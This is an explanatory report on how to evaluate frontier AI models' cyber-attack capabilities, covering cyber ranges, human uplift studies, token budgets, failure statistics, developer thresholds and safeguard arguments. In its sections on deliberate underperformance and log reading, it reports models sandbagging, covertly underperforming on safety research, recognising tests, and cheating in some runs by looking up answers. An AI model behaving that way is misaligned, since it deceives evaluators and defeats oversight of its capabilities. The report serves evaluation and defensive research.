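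According to Diario TI, the NCSC thinks that attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which gives a team that works around the clock a fair chance to respond. Its fastest run would fit into a single night, so a company whose security staff work only in the daytime might record the attack but not see it until the morning, too late to stop it.

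A range can include defenders, but they make the results harder to compare. A tired analyst may miss an intruder that a rested one would catch, so testers would need several defending teams to separate the model's ability from the team's performance. A simpler first step would be to save every alarm from a run without defenders and ask analysts afterwards when they would have intervened. This could show how visible the attack was, but not how the model would respond to being cut off.

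The July intrusion shows that at least some ability carries over from tests to real organisations. Haigh's judgement about British companies supports this for weak networks. There is much less evidence about networks with skilled, active defenders. AISI made the same point to Mathur's readers when it said that a real attacker still has to obtain initial access, get past the model's safeguards, and avoid or outpace anyone monitoring the network.

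### How a human uplift study works

A range usually shows what a model can do alone. A human uplift study measures how much more people can achieve when they have the model. It has four main steps:

1. The researchers choose a risk model and recruit people whose skills match its attacker.
2. They assign the participants at random to two groups, one with the model and the internet and the other with only the internet.
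3. Both groups attempt the same tasks, with the same time limit.
4. The researchers compare how many people succeed, how far they get and how long they take.

For the data analyst in the power grid example, the researchers would recruit people with technical jobs and no security training. They would also need a group of apprentices without the model, to test the template's claim that the analyst stays below the apprentice's level. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't.

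If a share *p*₁ of people succeed with the model and a share *p*₀ succeed without it, researchers commonly report either the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀. A rise from 1 to 4 per cent quadruples the success rate but adds only three successes in every hundred attempts, while a rise from 40 to 70 per cent less than doubles the rate but adds thirty. The difference is more useful for estimating damage, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successful attacks.

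Low success rates make these studies expensive because they require more participants. If 20 per cent of people succeed without the model and the model doubles this, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. If only 2 per cent succeed without the model, they need more than 1,100 in each group to detect a doubling. The biology trial had this problem because very few participants in either group finished. Counting completed steps helps, since people who never take over a network can still differ in how far they get. A range with 32 steps is well suited to this.

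Researchers can also underestimate uplift by accident. Participants may have little practice with AI agents, or too little time to learn to use them. The model may refuse requests that a determined attacker could get it to carry out. People in the control group may secretly use another model. A developer that wants to argue that its model is incapable of cyber misuse should therefore remove the model's refusals, train participants to use it and check what the control group is using.

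Studies with human users are easier to run in cyber than in biology, because participants need only computers and an isolated test network. But these studies give participants practice at attacking computers, so researchers have to choose participants and tasks with some care.

### What the cyber results leave out

The 2026 range results do not measure human uplift. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the two Astra models could help a human attacker. The Hack The Box contest had many human participants, but it compared AI teams with human teams. That comparison does not show uplift either, because a model that loses to people can still help them a great deal, and one that beats them can add little to what they could do with an older tool.

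The experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed about the volume of attacks. A trial could settle part of this disagreement by giving each participant several practice networks and counting how many they can attack in a week. It could not show how many criminals would use the model or how the police would respond.

AISI has also developed a way to measure how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Such work covers crimes that a network range leaves out. But an estimate of how useful a model's answers are does not show whether people succeed more often with the model, as the biology trial illustrated.

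A result for one model may also be weak evidence about the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did, so a trial with the older model could have been out of date within months. A developer that wants a reliable figure for its model will probably have to run its own trial, or at least repeat part of an existing one.

### Matching the test to the risk model

A range is the natural test when an attacker wants the model to carry out most of the attack. For example, a ransomware gang that has the skill but lacks staff might use agents to attack more companies. The developer should measure how often the agents succeed, what each success costs and how often a person has to step in, preferably on several different networks. A range that tests sabotage of a factory or power station has to include industrial equipment, as Cooling Tower does.

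A range is of little use for testing attacks that depend on deceiving people. In the invoice fraud scenario, the victim is an employee who believes a message, but Zero Energy had no real users. To test this scenario, a developer would need some participants to play the amateur, with and without the model, and others who had agreed to take part in a study of deceptive messages. The second group might be more suspicious than they would be at work, which would make the fraud look harder than it is.

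It is difficult to measure by either method how much a model would help skilled attackers who need help with only one stage of an attack. Experts are expensive to recruit, and a state's best hackers are unlikely to take part. A developer can instead give the model the results of the stages that an expert could complete and test whether it can complete the rest. For espionage, the test also needs active defenders on the simulated network and enough time for the model to work slowly, because a state group that wants to stay hidden for months gains little from an agent that sets off alarms on the first day.

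It makes sense to test the model alone on a simulated network before running a study with human users. If the model completes the attack reliably, the developer has strong evidence that it is capable of that attack, and a study with novices would mainly show whether they can get the agent running and find a way into the network. If the model fails, the developer still has to find out whether a person could help it past the point where it got stuck.

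## When a low score shows that a model is unable

A model can fail a test because it lacks the skill, but also because the testers stopped it too early, gave it poor tools or set it a broken task. The score looks the same in each case. Six things have to be true before a developer can use a low score as evidence of inability:

1. The safeguards were off, and the model really attempted the tasks.
2. The testers drew out the best performance they could.
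3. The model had enough computing.
4. The testers made enough runs.
5. The tasks predict the ability that an attacker needs.
6. The score limit comes from good measurements of what people can do.

### Refusals and weak elicitation

Refusals are the easiest problem to spot. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks that involved working out how a program functions. The developer should report refusals separately from failures, and a reviewer can ask for the number.

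Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Goemans and colleagues think the effort should match the attacker in the scenario, so a test for a scenario with amateur attackers needs less than one with state attackers. At the most demanding level, testers try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software around it and train it further on examples. They practise on a separate set of tasks until no failures have trivial causes, such as submitting the right flag in the wrong format, and further work brings little improvement.

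The lower standard for amateurs made more sense in 2024 than it does now. An amateur can download a framework such as ARTEX and get surrounding software that someone else has already improved, so testers should use software at least as good as any that can be downloaded. A state may have a private collection of flaws to train a model on. Testers can't copy that collection, so Goemans and colleagues recommend a lower score limit to allow for it.

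The way a model fails can show whether more elicitation might help. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model rarely lacked the individual techniques for a long attack, but was unreliable at ordering and adapting them. Irregular said that finding the model's upper limit might require different software and further elicitation. A reviewer should therefore ask for a record of each change the testers tried and the score it produced. If the last change still raised the score, the testers probably stopped too early.

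### How much computing to allow

Most tests limit how many tokens a model can use on each task. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens lifted GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 per cent horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. An online summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, attributes the higher figure to re-running the tasks the model had failed. If that is right, some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the higher limit. An attacker can also try again, so the lower figure would still be a poor basis for claiming that the model is incapable.

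AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar effect. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80 per cent horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models tend to need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

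A single failure can be misleading about what a model is able to do. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models on 71 CTF tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving at that limit. A score counted as having levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

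On The Last Ones, where the limit was 100 million tokens, two of five models leveled off. Claude Mythos Preview did so when it was already completing most of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A developer arguing that a model is unable needs a result like Sonnet 4.5's, where more computing no longer raises a low score. That result still applies only to the software the researchers used, which they deliberately kept simple.

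Extra tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit the token limit in about 81 per cent of its failed runs on Cybench, which suggested that the limit was too low. But doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed the model's success rate. That is a small increase, though, compared with the twentyfold one that AISI tried. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points, and about 8 per cent of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

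A reviewer should look at a graph of score against budget and at the share of failed runs that ended at the budget limit. A flat graph isn't enough by itself to show that a model is unable. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or turns can also flatten the graph, as can software that mishandles a model's record of its earlier work. The developer should therefore disclose every limit it set.

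Cost rarely justifies a small token budget on short tasks. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The non-expert in the template has up to $1,000, enough for about a hundred such runs.

### What twelve failures prove

A well-run test can still miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

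(1 − p)^n

If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance of twelve straight failures is 0.95^12, or about 54 per cent, so testers who make twelve runs will probably see no success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100).

Testers can also work backwards from the failures to the success rates that they rule out. The usual method is to find the highest rate at which so many failures in a row would still happen 5 per cent of the time. This is the 95 per cent upper bound:

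p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Beyond about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper bound. The bound is high after a short test because a few runs can rule out only high rates. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

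Showing that a model's success rate on a single task is below 1 per cent takes 299 straight failures. That would cost about $3,000 at $10 a run, or about $50,000 at $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy network. Even a 1 per cent success rate may be too high, since an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula works only if the runs are independent. If a broken tool makes every attempt fail, 299 runs provide no more evidence than one. Repeated runs on one task also provide little evidence about other tasks. If a model failed all five runs at each of 71 tasks, the numbers of runs and tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used, treating the 355 runs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.8 per cent on its success rate. A cautious reviewer would count each task once, which gives about 4 per cent.

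McFadyen and colleagues treat a task as solvable by a model only if the model solves it in at least two runs, which excludes lucky successes. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but even one success should count against a claim that a model is unable to do a task, because an attacker could also succeed by luck.

### Solvable tasks and fair comparisons

A model's failure at a task is not evidence of inability if the task was impossible. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI had misconfigured one of its tasks, so it had no solution. Developers can guard against this by having an expert solve each task first. AISI had not built a route to the goal in Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there were weak evidence of inability until the Astra models succeeded and proved that there was a way in.

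Failure on one kind of target may not predict failure on another. GPT-6 Astra failed against the fully hardened targets in Irregular's September tests but later took over the hardened Zero Energy network. A developer that concluded from those tests that Astra couldn't defeat hardened systems would have been wrong.

A test of complete attacks can also miss a model's ability to help with parts of an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the long scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, but Irregular still thought the model would noticeably help moderately skilled operators and would help experts with narrow subtasks. A reviewer should ask how far the model got before it failed, and whether a person could have done the remaining steps.

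The score limit is based on human results, so it may be too high or too low. If the "apprentices" in a study are unusually good, the limit will be too high and a dangerous model may score below it. A small group of participants may not be typical, but an expert's guess at how apprentices would score may be even less accurate. A reviewer needs to know how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, and what tools and how much time the participants had.

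An average can also hide a dangerous skill. Goemans and colleagues warn that combined scores may not represent the full range of a model's abilities. A model that scores below apprentices overall may still be much better at exploiting flaws, so the developer should publish a separate score for each skill.

Results from studies of people go out of date when the tools change. Sperisen and colleagues found that the harder CTFs were very difficult for both novices and people with technical skills, even with chatbots from 2025. In 2026, publicly available agents let anyone who could install Claude Code do complex tasks, including some that those participants had failed. A developer that used the chatbot results to argue that novices gain little from AI would have been underestimating the risk within about a year.

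### If a model holds back on purpose

A low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model may have done badly on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and that testers make enough runs that a capable model doing its best would be certain to succeed at least once. If the model fails every time and the reviewer is sure that it was trying, the reviewer can conclude that it lacks the ability. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a capable model would hold back throughout, the reviewer can be only about 91 per cent confident that this one is incapable. More runs of the same kind won't raise that confidence, because a model that is holding back will fail those too.

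There is limited evidence that models deliberately lower their scores on cyber tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, in which the company reported that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also warns that models could lower their scores on dangerous-capability tests, either on a person's instructions or by their own choice.

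*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a finding that is closer to a real case because it concerns a released model. But the tasks were safety research, and doing worse at one kind of work doesn't establish that a low score was the goal. As noted earlier, some models have also scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

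The best-documented misbehaviour in cyber tests is models cheating to succeed, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, rather than deliberately doing badly. This is some evidence that models usually try to do well in such tests, but a particular model could be an exception.

Further training can partly check whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability. In a study described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, one team trained a model to give wrong answers on instruction, and another team used further training to recover 88 to 99 per cent of its full performance. The study covered mathematics, science and programming, so the figures may not hold for hacking. The first team deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so the study is not evidence that models develop the behaviour by themselves. A large jump in score after a little extra training would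 be a warning sign, as would a score well below those of older models in the same family.

### Reading the logs

Many of these faults show up only in the logs, the step-by-step records of what a model did in each run. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to see the logs as well as the developer's account of its elicitation work. Reviewers can use the logs of a failed run to check whether the model refused, whether its tools worked, whether it ran out of tokens and how close it came to completing the task.

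The reviewer should also look for cheating. The Decoder reports that the five models AISI examined broke the rules in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs, for example by searching for answers online. AISI treats these rates as minimums, because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Cheating can lower a score as well as raise it. If a model spends its whole run looking for the answer online, testers may count the run as a failure without learning whether the model could have carried out the attack.

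Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute for reading the logs. In AISI's experiments, models described their rule-breaking as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

A reviewer can read every run if there are only twelve, but if there are several hundred, a random sample is enough to find a common fault. The developer shouldn't choose the sample. If 10 per cent of runs have a fault that the reviewer would recognise, reading 29 randomly chosen runs gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

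### Leaving a margin

A released model can become more useful to attackers through better software, further training, cheaper tokens or updates from its developer. A safety margin is the gap that developers leave between a model's measured score and the score they consider dangerous, to allow for such gains.

The margin may need to be large, because a model's results can improve greatly with more tokens. Suppose a developer decides that an 8-hour horizon would be dangerous and measures a horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, which leaves a fourfold margin. AISI's estimate for leading models rose about sevenfold when it allowed 50 million tokens, and the same increase here would give 14 hours. AISI gives a similar example with success rates, where a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million.

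A developer should therefore first test with a large budget and good software, and reserve the margin for gains it can't yet measure. If weaknesses in its own test use up the margin, none will be left for later improvements. Goemans and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be. The developer could base it on how much earlier models in the same family gained after release, then repeat the test before the model is likely to have gained that much.

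Forecasts are a weak basis for a margin, since AISI had expected Zero Energy to last through 2026. A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a larger margin from the start, because it can't withdraw the model later.

### A sample test report

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model can't take over a small company's network. The report below is invented, and so is the simulated network, which takes 32 steps to compromise.

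| Line in the report | Judgement |
|---|---|
| "We removed the model's refusals and filters." | The right condition, but the logs show that the model still refused to continue in two runs. |
| "A human expert took over the network in 18 hours." | Good. The task has a solution, so a failure can mean something. |
| "The model used our standard software and the best of three prompts." | Weak. Attackers can download other software, and nobody trained the model further. |
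| "Each run had 2.5 million tokens. Nine runs reached the limit." | A serious fault. Those nine runs might have succeeded with more tokens. |
| "The model took over the network in none of 12 runs." | Twelve full attempts would leave an upper bound of 22 per cent, but these were not twelve full attempts. |
| "It completed 11 steps on average and 26 in its best run." | This counts against inability. A person might have helped the model with the last six steps. |
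| "Three apprentices also failed, so the model is no better than an apprentice." | This doesn't follow. Three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 per cent, so the apprentices' true level is unknown. |
| "We saw no sign of deliberate underperformance." | This is worth only as much as the search for it, which the report doesn't describe. |
| "An outside firm approved a summary of our results." | The firm should have read the logs, where it would have found the refusals. |
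| "The model is incapable of taking over a company network." | Far too broad for one network, one set of software and a small budget. |

Without the two refusals, ten runs remain. They support the claim that the model, with this software and 2.5 million tokens, takes over this network less than about 26 per cent of the time. They don't show what it could do with more tokens, because nine of the ten stopped at the limit. In the other run, the model gave up before reaching the limit, but a single failure is compatible with any success rate up to 95 per cent. The developer should fix the refusals and repeat all twelve runs with 50 million tokens each, which would cost about $120 at AISI's average price.

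## Capability thresholds, the models that crossed them, and the arguments that remain

Suppose the developer in the sample report repeats its runs with a larger budget, and this time the model takes over the network. The developer then has to follow its own published rules. The large AI companies have each issued a framework with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. Once a company places a model at a threshold for cyberattacks, it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

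### What each developer treats as too much

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". It is also High if it can automate "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

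- With the help of tools, it finds zero-days and writes working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and needs no person to intervene.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI has to protect a High model against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

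Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world that has no generative AI. Google then requires a safety case before releasing the model. Google treats a model below all its thresholds as acceptable because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. This inability argument no longer applies once a model crosses the cyber threshold.

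The Frontier Model Forum's entry for Anthropic is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic's 2025 policy was a weaker commitment than OpenAI's thresholds. It named cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold, because the company was still unsure where the limit should lie and which safeguards should follow. The forum's list dates from January 2026, so Anthropic may have changed its position since the 2025 policy.

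The forum's February 2026 report sets out the thresholds of six companies, which the table below summarises.

| Company | Who gets help, or what acts alone | What would be too much |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation, beyond what public research and tools allow |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
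| Google | Not specified | Enough added harm to count as severe |
| Meta | Mostly the model alone | Taking over a well-protected corporate network, exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or causing widespread economic damage through scams |
| Microsoft (High) | A person of low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft (Critical) | A person of low skill, or a well-resourced expert | Exploiting major flaws (low skill), or using new strategies against hardened targets (expert) |
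| OpenAI (High) | Mostly the model alone | Removing the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out |
| OpenAI (Critical) | The model alone | Zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or complete new attacks on hardened targets |

According to the forum, most of these thresholds reflect the worry that a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it could carry out a whole attack on its own. But nobody has agreed on what "significantly" means, or how well protected a target must be to count as hardened, so two companies could make different decisions based on the same test results. For example, the Astra models' success on AISI's hardened network looks close to Meta's description of an automated takeover, despite the router error and the missing defenders. Under Google's wording, the same result would only be a starting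 point for estimating how much harm the models add.

The thresholds also leave out a lot of ordinary crime. Murray and colleagues estimated the largest rise in losses for invoice fraud by an amateur, which fits only Meta's threshold for scams, and only if it happens on a large scale. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On the estimate by Anterola and colleagues, a model that raised the world's cybercrime losses by 1 per cent would add about $5 billion a year, far below OpenAI's threshold. A safety case needs to show that the model adds no unacceptable cyber risk, so showing that it did not reach a developer's threshold is not enough.

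### How the ratings rose in 2026

No single test settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The leaders are judging their own product, but they have little reason to exaggerate its capabilities, because a high rating delays them and reduces sales.

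Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that could write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This description sets a lower bar than the framework in one respect, because assisting with an intrusion is easier than automating one.

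In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber capability. The evidence was mixed, since the model did very well at exploiting known web flaws but completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, without waiting for proof that it was capable. This is consistent with a safety case, where the developer has to show that a model is incapable.

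Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that the model could apparently find and exploit flaws in almost any website or browser, and that Anthropic gave it only to key organisations so that they could fix such flaws. Independent evidence supported this caution, because the model had become the first to take over AISI's simulated company network. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.4-Cyber in the same month.

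OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol remained at High.

Three days later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, and also rated it High. Yet Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find two unknown flaws in the V8 browser engine that together let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. A Critical rating requires that a model be able to find zero-days in many systems without people directing the work, so finding one in a hardened program is evidently not enough.

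OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September. The company cited Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, the two zero-days it used in a newer test, and assessments led by human experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that merely opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results fit the zero-day condition. Because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, the rating is compatible with Irregular's finding that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

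The rating was also the first test of OpenAI's promise to halt development. The company had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. The post describes what the safeguards must prevent but gives no required level of reliability that an outsider could check, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI met a Critical standard or decided that its existing safeguards were good enough.

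GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers on 5 November, is also Critical. The company's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, and cautions that independent verification is limited. The Firefox result has the most outside support, because Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified the flaws itself and has fixed many of them.

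In a test of attacks on websites, GPT-6 Cyber found only 40.3 per cent of the existing flaws. This doesn't support an inability argument, since an attacker may need only one flaw.

### Which models can no longer rely on inability

| Model | Why a general claim of inability is unavailable |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High, so the claim is unproven, though nobody has refuted it |
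| Claude Mythos Preview | It took over a simulated company network, and Anthropic restricted it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI rated both High |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI rated both Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | It took over AISI's hardened network in every run |

Claude Mythos 5.1 probably belongs with them, because Anthropic offers it only to vetted users for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, as Rediff reports.

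Whether Google's Gemini 4 Argon crossed a cyber threshold is less certain. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first limited the model to approved defenders because of its advanced cyber abilities. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers how well the model's cyber safeguards resist jailbreaks as well as how capable the model is, so Google is evidently not relying only on the model being incapable of cyber misuse. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds", but does not say there whether the cyber threshold is one of them.

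### Smaller models and single scenarios

Developers can still make the general claim about some small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which did badly on ExploitBench. But size is a poor guide to cyber capability, because training matters too. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with extra security training. OpenAI found that it did better than Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse, according to Help Net Security. A small model trained for hacking could likewise beat a larger general one.

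Developers often make small models by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. OpenAI ordinarily adds no new safety measures to a model distilled from one below the High level. This is sensible, since the small model will rarely be more capable than the large one. But if the large model is High or Critical, the developer can't assume that distillation removed the dangerous abilities, and has to test the small model separately.

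The developer of a strong model can also claim inability for one named scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardened network, so OpenAI could have claimed that Sol could not take over such a network by itself. If the claim held, OpenAI's safeguards would not have to stop an amateur from telling Sol to do the whole job, but they would still have to stop an expert from using it for the one stage the expert finds difficult.

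Claims of this kind can fail even where unusual equipment seems likely to stop a general model, as in a power grid, the target in the template of Goemans and colleagues. OpenAI tested this with Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, on a mock power plant. According to Dragos's chief AI officer, quoted by Help Net Security, the testers told the model almost nothing. It distinguished the plant's control equipment from the ordinary computers, then found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data from protective relays, the devices that cut off power when something goes wrong.

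The test did not show that the model could cause a blackout, or that an untrained analyst could have used the flaws. But the template's claim is only that a model can't bring the analyst up to an apprentice's level at finding and exploiting such flaws. OpenAI would find that claim very hard to defend for GPT-6 Cyber.

Several narrow claims don't establish a general one either. A developer that shows its model can't help in three of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios still needs another argument for the other six, and for any scenario that nobody has written down.

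### Adding little to what attackers already have

In a marginal-risk argument, a developer admits that its model is capable but argues that it adds little to what attackers can already get. Google openly accepts this argument and considers the extra risk from releasing its own model likely to be low if another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards.

OpenAI allows the argument only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly discloses the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

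The argument has three premises: attackers can obtain the other model, it is about as useful to them in the relevant scenario, and it will remain available. Evidence of usefulness should come from testing both models on the same targets with the same software and budget, and with refusals removed wherever an attacker could remove them. An average over many tasks isn't enough, because an open model might be just as good at trying leaked passwords but much worse at getting through a hardened network.

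In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated earlier in the year, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open models can. The developer of the newest closed model therefore can't honestly say that it adds nothing to what open models can do, though the developer of a closed model that is half a year old may be able to.

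Published weights are the firmest basis for comparison because nobody can withdraw them. A developer that compares its model with a rival's closed model has a weaker case, since the rival may improve its filters at any time. Two companies could also each use the other's weak safeguards to excuse their own.

The argument also allows risk to build up over several releases. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that raises the possible damage by 10 per cent over the previous one (the numbers are invented). Each can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but together they have raised the damage by 61 per cent. Google avoids part of this problem by defining its threshold against a world without generative AI. The problem returns when Google decides whether the risk is acceptable, because it then takes other companies' models into account.

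### What a safeguards argument has to show

The developer of a closed model that is clearly capable and ahead of the open ones needs a safeguards argument. OpenAI says it could argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring stops them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. The argument also depends on the security of the weights.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | What could make it false |
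|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters hold | Skilled outsiders make many attempts to get past them on the version that customers use | A new jailbreak, or a harmful job split into innocent-looking parts |
| Monitoring works in time | Exercises that measure the time from the first bad request to the closed account | A fast attack, or one spread over many accounts |
| Approved users are trustworthy | Identity checks, records of what each user may test, and trials of account theft | A stolen account, or a tester who exceeds a contract |
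| Nobody steals the weights | Repeated attempts by testers to break into the developer's own systems | An insider, or a capable state |

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. These percentages are better for comparing the two models than for estimating the danger from either, partly because an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. The real figure could be much lower, because OpenAI also runs separate misuse filters, or much higher, if somebody finds a jailbreak that works on almost every request.

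Monitoring has to be fast because an attack can finish within one night, as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's hardened network did. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers broke into some of their targets before Anthropic closed their accounts.

OpenAI controls access through a programme called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that users must prove their identity, sign legally binding agreements and accept continuous monitoring, and that they have also needed hardware security keys since September 2026. IBTimes Australia adds that programs calling GPT-6 Cyber must connect from approved networks by default.

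Restricting access to a model changes which premises matter most in its safety case. GPT-6 Cyber exists to carry out requests that Astra refuses, so its safety case can't rely much on refusals and rests mainly on vetting and monitoring. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If 5,000 people had access to such a model and one account in 1,000 ended up with an attacker (both figures are invented), five attackers would have it.

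Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber avoided a forbidden target in 99.93 per cent of tests, even without special safety instructions. This result is reassuring about the model's own conduct but provides little evidence about misuse, because a user can lie about which targets are allowed.

If someone steals the weights, the other three premises no longer matter. Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models at its cyber threshold. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, but thinks even stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation, partly because automated defences could help society adapt after a theft. That may be reasonable, but a developer who relies on this reasoning shouldn't claim in a safety case that the safeguards would stop a determined state from stealing the model.

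### What refusals cost defenders

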